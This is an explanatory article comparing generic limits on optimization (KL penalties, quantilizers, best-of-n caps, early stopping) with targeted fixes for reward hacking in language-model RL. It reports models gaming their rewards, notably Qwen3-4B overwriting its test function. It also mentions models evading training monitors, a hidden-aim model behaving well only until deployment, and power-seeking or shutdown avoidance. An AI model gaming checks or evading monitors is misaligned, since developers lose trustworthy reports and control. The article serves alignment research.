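# The capability cost of limiting optimization in general compared with fixing diagnosed failures

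## What are the two ways of dealing with a reward that can be gamed?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A language model produces several responses to a task, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Developers now rely on this method in the later stages of building language models, to make them follow instructions and to improve their mathematics and programming. The reward is usually a stand-in for what the developers want, chosen because a computer can calculate it easily, and a model trained hard enough on it may learn to raise the reward without doing the task.

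Developers can limit how far the model pushes the score during training, regardless of what the score is or how it might fail, or they can find out what is wrong with the score, fix it, and then train harder than before. AI safety researchers disagree about which approach sacrifices less capability, and about whether competing companies will accept the loss from either.

### A coding model and its tests

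Take a model that is learning to write programs. Each task describes a problem, the model submits code, and an automated check called a verifier runs the code against a set of tests. The code earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The model can get the reward by solving the problem or, if it has access to the test code, by changing the tests.

*Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to game its reward while training on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The model could overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that evaluated its answers. Nobody prompted or trained it to do so, but it found this loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the experimenters observed, and it used the loophole 79% of the time.

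In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), experimenters trained four open models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming tasks, using a deliberately leaky evaluator to decide which programs passed. This pass signal is the proxy reward, the score on which the system trains. The true reward is how well the system does what its developers want, which here is to write programs that solve the stated problem. Nobody can measure the true reward exactly, so experimenters approximate it with an evaluator they trust more. In this study, they kept a strict evaluator out of training and used it only for audits, which are separate, more reliable checks of whether a rewarded program was correct. They could then compare the leaky pass rate with the strict one.

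Reward hacking and overoptimization are easy to confuse. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains the model proxy reward but fails the intended task. Overoptimization is the stage of training in which further optimization of the proxy makes the true reward fall. A model can hack some of its tasks while still getting better overall. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the exact relation between hacking and true reward for the case in which the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If *p* is the share of responses that pass and *q* is the share of those passes that are hacks, the proxy reward is *p* and the true reward is *p*(1 − *q*).

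Some invented numbers show how hacking can increase before overoptimization sets in. Suppose that early in training the coding model passes 60% of its tasks and tampers in 5% of those passes, so it truly solves 57%. Later it passes 80% and tampers in a fifth of them, so it solves 64%, which is an improvement despite the extra hacking. Later still it passes 95% and tampers in half of them, and the share it solves drops to 47.5%. In general, if *p* is the pass rate, *q* is the share of passes that involve tampering, and a dot marks a rate of change, the rising pass rate adds correct programs at the rate (1 − *q*)*ṗ* and the increase in tampering removes them at the rate *pq̇*. Overoptimization sets in when the losses exceed the gains. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the pass rate will not notice the decline.

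### Four ways for a proxy to break

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four mechanisms behind the law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally.

- In the regressional case the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest proxy value also picks a lucky error. The best-scoring program out of a thousand is probably a good one, but it is likely to be somewhat worse than its score, because the tests happened to miss its bugs.
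- In the extremal case the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, and strong optimization pushes the system out of that range to places where the relation no longer holds. Among the programs people normally write, those that pass more tests tend to be more correct, but a program under extreme selection for passing may be nothing more than a list of the expected outputs.
- In the causal case someone raises the proxy by a route that does not run through the goal, and the correlation between them disappears. A model that overwrites `run_tests()` does this, much like a teacher who improves a class's results by editing the marks.
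- In the adversarial case another agent with goals of its own knows what the proxy is and arranges to score well on it. A model with a hidden aim could write flawless code for as long as the tests determine whether developers deploy it, and pursue the aim afterwards.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss cobra effects, in which an incentive leads an agent to manipulate the measure, and they class these as adversarial. If we think of the coding model as an agent responding to an incentive, its tampering could count as a cobra effect.

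The four categories call for different remedies. Garrabrant points out that when the only problem is regressional, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, so restraint would reduce performance with no benefit. He recommends restraint for the extremal case. For the causal case he suggests checking that the proxy brings about the goal, and for the adversarial case he admits he has very little to offer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that the four tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A developer who has dealt with the early ones therefore can't assume that the later ones are absent, and extremal failures in particular may be undetectable under weak optimization.

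### Restraining everything, or repairing one fault

A generic limit restricts how hard any proxy is optimized, and is applied without knowing how that proxy fails. The most familiar example is the KL penalty. Developers keep a copy of the model from before the training, called the reference policy, and measure how far the new model's distribution of outputs has moved from it. The measure is the KL divergence, in units called nats, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Other generic limits act on the choice among options. A satisficer takes the first option that clears a threshold. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction *q* of options drawn from a trusted distribution (a different *q* from the hacked share above), whereas an ordinary optimizer would take the single best. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) propose stopping training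 early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimize beyond a certain point.

These methods are attractive because none of them requires anyone to know about `run_tests()`, but that is also why they can reduce capability. A KL penalty discourages the coding model from departing from its old behavior, and the penalty is the same whether the new behavior is a better algorithm or an edit to the test file. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this point. Because this kind of regularization uses only the model and the verifier's verdicts, it cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers.

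A diagnosed fix is a change to the reward, data, environment or training that targets an identified cause of failure. The developers of the coding model might read its submissions, notice the overwritten function, and make the test file read-only. They might also run a second, hidden copy of the tests, or add a monitor, which is a classifier that flags suspected hacks during training, and penalize whatever it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies monitors in three environments, one of which has this overwriting loophole, and warns that a model may learn to evade a monitor it trains against. Once a fix works, the developers can optimize the reward without limiting how far the model moves from the reference policy. But the fix addresses only the fault they found, so a read-only test file would not stop the model from submitting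 a program that lists the expected outputs.

Moya and colleagues sort existing methods into those that constrain optimization, improve feedback, or detect and correct hacking. The constraints correspond to generic limits. The other two count as diagnosed fixes only when they address a known cause. For example, a company that buys more human ratings of everything improves its reward without diagnosing a failure.

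Some methods fall between the two. They rest on a guess about where proxies generally go wrong, and they restrain the model mostly there. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward, on the theory that sharp peaks are often errors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training over short horizons, in which a coding agent learns to write tests and to write code in separate stretches of training. The agent then has no incentive to write easy tests so that it can pass them later.

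### Cost compared with what?

Capability cost is the true performance that developers give up because of a safety measure, compared with a stated alternative. The size of the loss depends largely on that alternative, as an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that compared the final answer with the known solution, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The other was a score from a second language model, the judge. The judge was given the right answer, but the model in training could still get undeserved credit by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives true accuracy on held-out problems.

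| | Before training | Rule, no penalty | Rule, KL penalty | Judge, no penalty | Judge, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule as reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. With the judge as reward, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing, and the model scored 55.5%, almost 54 points higher than it did without the penalty. That is still more than 17 points below what the larger model reached when it trained on the rule without a penalty. Which comparison is appropriate depends on what the developers would otherwise have done. The 17-point loss is the relevant figure if they could have obtained an accurate reward at a tolerable cost, and the 54-point gain is the relevant one if their only alternative was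 to train on the flawed judge without a penalty.

These are small models tested on one benchmark, and only the smaller one has results from three random seeds, so the effect sizes are tentative. The reversal of sign is better supported because it also appears elsewhere. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model trained on an ordinary learned reward had a win rate of 40.2% with a KL penalty and 7.2% without one. A model trained on a pessimistic reward, built to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, did better without the penalty.

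### The alignment tax

Capability cost is one part of the alignment tax, which is the total extra cost, in performance, money or time, of building a system safely relative to building an unsafe equivalent. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano with making the term popular. According to *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, there is no reason to deploy the unsafe version if the tax is zero, and the safe version has lost all its performance if the tax is at its maximum.

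Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the burden of aligning a model into three taxes, on performance, development and time to deployment. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to recover it. If a safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, its performance tax is 100%. This tax can also be negative, since safety training sometimes improves a model's scores. The development tax covers researchers, computing and human feedback. His rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and he estimated that the process would take about three once the tools existed.

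A generic limit such as a KL penalty takes little effort to add, and its main drawback is reduced performance. A diagnosed fix may not reduce performance at all, but researchers have to spend time finding the fault first, which delays the release. The next fault may require the same work and delay.

The tax also includes optimization that developers forgo. Optimizing any imperfect proxy too far makes the true reward fall, but a proxy closer to the real goal can safely be optimized further. The larger Qwen model is consistent with this, since the rule held up under unrestrained training while the judge did not. On this view, repairing a reward removes a bad behaviour and also increases how much training the reward can withstand. But the proxy has to stay close to the goal under optimization. A proxy that agrees with the goal on ordinary responses can still fail in the extremal way, and measuring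 agreement before training will not reveal this.

Some argue that general restraint reduces performance too much for developers to use it. Google DeepMind makes this judgement about uniform limits on how hard a system optimizes while it is running. Others, including Maier and colleagues, argue that restraint is required because nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful.

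## How do generic limits work, and why do they cost performance?

Some generic limits, such as quantilizers, KL penalties and capped best-of-n selection, keep a system close to a distribution of behaviour that its developers already trust. Others work differently: early stopping ends optimization before it is complete, and an aspiration-based agent aims for a target level instead of the maximum. Developers can use any of these methods without diagnosing a failure, but the mathematical guarantees usually depend on something more, such as an assumption about how large or how common the proxy's errors are. Part of the lost capability comes from having to assume the worst about those errors.

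### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor devised the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over options, such as the programs that competent human programmers would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. It ranks these options by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks at random from those in the proportions of the trusted distribution. It imitates the programmers when *q* = 1, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it approaches an ordinary optimizer that picks the best-scoring program they could have written.

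The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of option *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. Since the quantilizer keeps a fraction *q* of the probability and scales it up to a total of one, no option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that option *a* does and the proxy fails to record, where harm is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all options gives

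E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) E_D[*c*].

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the harm expected under the trusted distribution. The derivation doesn't use the proxy, so the bound holds however wrong the proxy is. If human programmers would tamper with the tests once in 10,000 submissions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 tampers at most once in 1,000, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most once in 100. An ordinary optimizer might tamper every time. The quantilizer's expected harm is close to the bound when nearly all the harmful options are in the top fraction, and reward hacks tend to be there because they score well.

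To estimate how much performance this protection sacrifices, suppose the scores of options under the trusted distribution follow a normal distribution. The average score of the top fraction *q* is then φ(*z*)/*q* standard deviations above the overall average, where *z* is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For *q* = 0.1, the cut-off is 1.28 and the chosen options average about 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. For *q* = 0.01, the cut-off is 2.33 and the average is 2.67. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth therefore adds 0.91 standard deviations to the average score and raises the harm bound from 10 to 100. Another tenfold increase in the bound would add only 0.70. A developer who lowers the bound from 100 to 10 gives up about a third of the improvement over the trusted distribution.

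In the regressional case, this loss has no benefit. If proxy and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the true gain is 1.40 standard deviations at the larger *q* and 2.13 at the smaller. The quantilizer also never picks an option to which the trusted distribution gives no probability, so it can't pick a good program that no human would write, whatever the value of *q*.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilization is the best strategy available. He splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder is not too bad on average under the trusted distribution. If the proxy can overrate an option by any amount but can underrate it only up to a fixed limit, quantilization has the best worst-case guarantee. Tampering with tests fits this case because it earns a high score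 for worthless work. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading proxies. They earned more true reward than a reinforcement learning agent in all three, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three where quantilization has a theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a sample of recorded human play and only approximated the ideal choice, so they might not meet that guarantee in practice.

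Repeated choices weaken the bound. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because a system that quantilizes separately at each of *T* steps can make a harmful sequence of steps up to (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely. With *q* = 0.1 and ten steps, that factor is ten billion. For the coding model, quantilizing over whole programs would be safer than quantilizing over lines.

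A bound can also be based on the number of errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that moves among many states, a few of which display a false reward. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, lists those that display a reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and high ones are common enough that, for any level δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a true reward of δ or more. If at most a share *c* of the states is corrupt, a threshold of 1 − √*c* guarantees the agent an average reward of at least (1 − √*c*)². That is about 0.94 with 0.1% of states corrupt, but only 0.47 with 10% corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also prove that without any assumption about the errors, no agent can be sure of doing well, because its worst-case loss is at least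 half that of the worst possible agent.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty rules nothing out and charges the model for moving away from the reference policy. Write π_ref(*y*) for the probability that the reference policy gives response *y*, *r*(*y*) for the proxy reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))].

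Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the best possible policy is

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof rewrites the objective as β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions match, π\* must be the optimum. A large β keeps it close to the reference policy and a small β lets the reward dominate.

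Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂) = [π_ref(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₂)] × exp((*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))/β).

If the two responses earn equal proxy reward, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy for any β. So if a clever new algorithm and an overwritten test file both pass, weakening the penalty makes both more common by the same factor, and strengthening it makes both rarer by the same factor.

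To illustrate when this matters, the table applies the formula to two versions of a programming task, using invented numbers. In both, the reference policy writes a correct program 2% of the time, tampers with the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails and earns nothing. In the first version, correct programs and tampering both earn a reward of 1. In the second, the reward is the share of ten tests passed and one test is faulty, so a correct program earns 0.9 while tampering still earns 1.

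| Penalty strength β | Correct (equal reward) | Tampering (equal reward) | Correct (tampering earns more) | Tampering (tampering earns more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.9% | 20.9% | 32.6% | 24.3% |
| 0.15 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| 0.10 | 66.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| 0.05 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 21.3% | 78.7% |

With equal rewards, the share of correct programs keeps rising as the penalty weakens. It is about 25 percentage points lower at β = 0.25 than at β = 0.05, and a third of the programs that pass at β = 0.25 are still hacks. The stronger penalty reduces tampering from 33% of submissions to 21%, though, so developers who consider a tampered program much worse than a failed one might still want it. With unequal rewards, the share of correct programs peaks at about 48% near β = 0.15 and falls sharply as the penalty weakens further, even though tampering earns only a tenth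 of a point more. The formula divides that small difference by β before exponentiating it, so a weak penalty greatly magnifies it.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. Dymetman argues that a language model usually cannot represent the ideal distribution, and that a weak penalty then pushes it towards a handful of responses that pass. In his toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, and nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. At β = 0.1, the trained model produces just one of those nine 97% of the time. In a coding task, nothing in the objective would prevent the response it settles on from being a hack. The ratio of good to bad passes can therefore rise or fall in practice.

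Unlike the quantilizer, the KL penalty limits only the average drift from the reference policy and places no fixed ceiling on how much more likely a single extreme response can become. This is one reason why KL limits can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If scores under the reference policy are normally distributed, the KL-penalized optimum is the same bell curve moved upwards, and a shift of *m* standard deviations gives a KL divergence of *m*²/2 nats. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives 0.5 nats, two gives 2 nats and three gives 4.5 nats.

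### Best-of-n with a cap

In best-of-n selection, the system draws *n* responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It involves no training, and a cap on *n* is the limit. Researchers commonly state the resulting drift as

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula gives an upper bound, which can be far above the true value. Its simplest example has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. However large *n* is, the result can't move further from the reference policy than log 2, or 0.69 nats, yet for *n* = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that *n* draws rarely contain a repeat, as with long texts. On tasks with short answers, a developer who sets the cap from the formula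 may restrict selection much more than intended.

Best-of-*n* also bounds expected harm. It can return a response only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it, which happens with probability at most *n* times the response's probability under the reference policy. Expected harm is therefore at most *n* times its value under the reference policy, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. The next table compares the two methods for normally distributed scores, with the reference policy as the quantilizer's trusted distribution.

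| Harm bound, relative to the reference policy | Average score, quantilizer | KL, quantilizer | Average score, best-of-n | KL, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.76 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 times | 2.67 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 times | 3.37 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the reference average, and the KL values are in nats. For the same harm bound, the quantilizer scores a little higher, while best-of-n drifts less. Which method seems to give up less performance depends on whether the developers want to limit the worst case or the average drift.

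The returns from drawing more responses diminish quickly. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-*n* response scores higher on the proxy than a fresh response from the reference policy at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. Nine draws give a win rate near 90% and 99 draws give one near 99%, so a moderate cap gives up little on tasks where the reference policy already produces good answers fairly often.

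### Stopping early

Early stopping limits the amount of training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule for small worlds with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is then a direction in the space of such lists, and the lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it meets a face, then along the faces in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest.

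The proxy's error is the angle θ between its direction and the true reward's, after removing any component that no policy can affect. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° they are unrelated. While the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, the true reward rises for any θ below 90°. Along a face, the policy moves at an angle α to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is on the other side of the proxy's, at an angle of α + θ to the policy's movement. The true reward is certain to rise only while α + θ is below 90°, so the safe choice is to stop training once α reaches 90° − θ. If developers know that θ is at most 20°, they can train until α reaches 70°, but if θ could be as large as 60°, they have to stop at 30°.

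The developers need an upper bound on θ, but they don't need to know which behaviours the proxy overrates. The bound is hard to get in practice because it requires some independent information about the true reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low, and training ends sooner if it is cautiously high.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the problem is in grid worlds, randomly generated worlds and branching trees. They drew random pairs of reward functions and blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%. The rule loses reward because it must stop early enough for the worst true reward within the angle θ, and most true rewards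 in that range are less adverse. In the four-fifths of cases without a fall, training to the end would have been at least as good as stopping. These proportions come from randomly drawn rewards in small worlds, so they don't show how often language model training would go wrong.

### Aiming for a target

The methods described so far still prefer a higher proxy reward to a lower one. An aspiration-based agent instead has a target range and treats anything within it as equally acceptable. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each, where the agent gains nothing by buying an eleventh piece of fruit.

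Their algorithm first finds a small set of reference policies whose expected results surround the target, which shows that the target is achievable. At each step, the agent chooses a candidate action freely. If that action would take the expected total off target, the agent randomizes between it and a counteracting action, with probabilities that keep the expected total on target. Suppose the target is 10, the free action leads to an expected total of 14, and a counteracting action leads to 4. Choosing the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 gives 10 on average. The agent then sets a new target for whichever state comes next. It meets the original target in expectation if it has a complete and correct model of a finite world in which no state recurs. Learned versions for larger worlds are at an early stage.

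Many policies usually meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues use safety criteria to choose among them. The agent can favour actions that reduce the variance of the result, that stay close to a default policy learned from people, or that avoid states from which a malfunction could cause widespread disorder. They advise against maximizing a score for any of these criteria, since that score is a proxy too, and suggest choosing at random with only a bias towards higher-scoring actions.

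A target gives up any performance between it and the best achievable result. The fruit buyer loses nothing, because nobody wanted more than ten. Programming has no such stopping point, and a developer who sets the target at an 80% pass rate deliberately gives up the other 20%. A target also offers little protection if the measure is easy to game. An agent that must pass 80% of the tests can get there by overwriting the test function on some of the tasks. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that incentives to gain power arise under a wide range of decision procedures, not just for optimal agents. An agent with a modest target may still have reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown if that makes success more certain, so the explicit safety criteria are still needed.

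### When a limit costs nothing

It would be wrong to conclude that limits reduce performance everywhere. They cost most where the best behaviour is rare under the reference policy. Dymetman gives the exact price for a pass/fail reward. If the reference policy passes with probability *A*, the smallest KL divergence that can raise the pass rate to μ is

μ log(μ/*A*) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − *A*)).

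For a target of 90%, this comes to 0.37 nats if the reference policy already passes half the time, 1.76 nats if it passes 10% of the time, 3.82 at 1% and 5.89 at 0.1%. The same penalty therefore has very different effects on easy and hard tasks. With a β of about 0.23, a pass rate of 10% can rise to 90%, but a pass rate of 1% can rise only to 45%, and one of 0.1% only to 7.5%. Best-of-n has the same weakness. If the reference policy finds a good solution once in a thousand attempts, 100 draws have less than a 10% chance of including one. Hard tasks are often the reason developers wanted the training. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long chains of reasoning drops the KL penalty as needlessly conservative.

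At the other end, a limit doesn't reduce performance if the reference policy already meets the target, or if the limit forbids only what the developers would not have done anyway, such as a cap of 100 draws for a company with the resources for only 16. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to carry out a set of other tasks, so that the agent disturbs its surroundings as little as possible. The method is generic because it requires no list of the damage to avoid. Turner reports that it did not sacrifice performance on the intended task in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolve by simple rules. It can preserve performance only when the agent can do the task without the side effects, and the penalty would greatly reduce the performance of an agent whose job was to rebuild its surroundings.

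A limit can also raise performance if it keeps training from going past the point where performance peaks. In the invented coding task where tampering earns slightly more, increasing β from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the share of correct programs from 21% to 48%. A limit also raised performance in a real case, the larger Qwen model trained on a flawed judge.

This benefit depends on setting the limit near the peak. Raising β further, from 0.15 to 0.25, loses 15 of the points gained, and the proxy reward doesn't show where the peak was. Developers can find the peak by auditing samples during training, which shows when the true reward starts to fall but not why. Without audits, they have to choose the limit by guessing at the proxy's error, and a cautious guess lowers performance even in runs where nothing would have gone wrong.

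## How much performance have generic limits cost in experiments?

To measure how much a limit reduces performance, experimenters need two training runs that differ only in the limit, and a measure of true reward that neither run trained on. Human judgement is the obvious measure, but collecting enough of it is expensive. That expense is the main reason researchers had not charted overoptimization carefully before 2022, though they had often seen it.

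### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by using a large reward model instead. A reward model is a language model trained to score responses by predicting which of two responses people would prefer. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its score counted as the true reward. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then used the results to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

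The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* is the initial rate of improvement and *b* measures how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

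The best-of-*n* curve also shows how much gain a cautious limit gives up. The gain peaks at *a*²/4*b*, when *d* = *a*/2*b*. A limit set at a fraction *f* of that distance keeps *f*(2 − *f*) of the maximum gain, so a limit at 80% of the distance keeps 96%, one at half keeps 75%, and one at a tenth keeps 19%. Since KL divergence is *d*², half the distance uses a quarter of the nats. If the peak came at 1,000 draws, for example, 11 draws would achieve about three-quarters of the maximum gain. The curve is symmetrical, so going 50% too far also leaves 75% of the gain, and going twice as far leaves none. A moderately cautious limit therefore loses little on this curve. Caution causes large losses when the limit is far below the peak, which is where developers may set it if they know little about the proxy's errors.

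The decline suggests that the proxies had worse problems than noise. Gao and colleagues prove that if a proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the noise is normal or tightly bounded, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which optimization produces responses unlike any the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*, so the same amount of optimization did less damage.

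Gao and colleagues also trained with KL penalties of several strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference policy. A stronger penalty made the model settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. If this result is general, a KL penalty can help only by ending optimization at a good point, so a developer who audits samples and stops at the peak gains nothing by adding one. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

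A KL limit in nats also doesn't transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* selection to reach a similar gold score, so a limit that suits one would be much too tight or too loose for the other.

### Resetting the reference policy

Later experiments suggest that how a model moves away from its reference policy matters, as well as how far. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, again using a large reward model to provide the true reward. In some runs they used reference resets, replacing the reference policy with the current model about every 200 steps. The KL penalty then applies only to the model's movement since the last reset.

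In theory, resetting should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each round of training multiplies a response's probability by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant. After *k* rounds the factor is exp(*kr*/β), the same as for one round at strength β/*k*. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one round at β = 0.06, and in the experiment the two reached similar proxy rewards. But the true reward was much higher with resets, and no fixed strength could match it. Gradually weakening the penalty during training recovered only part of the difference.

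Resets produced large gains for three of the four models. The share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the one with 2.8 billion. It rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smaller Qwen 2.5 model and was almost unchanged, at about 82%, for the larger one. The smaller Pythia model with resets did better than the larger one with an ordinary penalty. In the three cases with large gains, 8 to 16 points of the loss under a fixed KL penalty came from the form of the limit, and resets, which also restrain optimization, recovered them. Resets require many more training steps, because they help only if training continues after the reward has levelled off.

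### Avoiding steep rewards

According to Ackermann and colleagues, resets helped because, as training continued on the plateau, the model drifted to regions where small changes to its parameters made little difference to its score and where the reward model was more accurate. They then turned to gradient regularization, a limit that directly steers training toward such regions. Other researchers had developed it for supervised learning, and they adapted it to reinforcement learning on language models.

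The argument starts from two nearly identical responses. People should value them about equally, so if the proxy scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. Suppose that the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most *l* and the proxy rewards by more than *K*, where *K* is greater than *l*. Let σ be the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Then the proxy's excess error in predicting preferences is at least

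2(σ(*K*) − σ(*l*))² × (the share of response pairs for which this happens).

With *l* = 0.5 and *K* = 2, the proxy predicts that at least 88% of people agree on a preference when at most 62% do. If training keeps the model away from steep parts of the reward, fewer pairs have this mismatch, so this source of error shrinks. The full proof assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not, so the support for applying it to language models comes from experiments.

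At each training step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest and whose length measures the steepness. It then moves the parameters a tiny distance along the gradient and calculates it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how the steepness is changing, so the algorithm uses it to adjust the update towards regions where the reward changes less steeply. The procedure has no term or constraint to keep the model close to its old behaviour.

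This gives a second standard for judging the KL penalty. The table again uses the GSM8K maths problems, and either the rule or the judge model supplies the reward.

| Model and reward | Accuracy with gradient regularization | KL penalty compared with no limit | KL penalty compared with gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 56.2% | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
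| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 75.7% | −0.5 points | −3.3 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 41.0% | +3.5 points | −16.8 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 67.8% | +53.6 points | −12.3 points |

The smaller model lost about 8 points with the rule, but it would probably have lost less with a well-chosen penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues took the penalty's strength from other experiments and did not tune it for these problems. For the larger model, removing the same penalty had almost no effect under the rule but caused a collapse under the judge. The problems and the training method were otherwise alike, so the difference comes from how easily the reward could be gamed.

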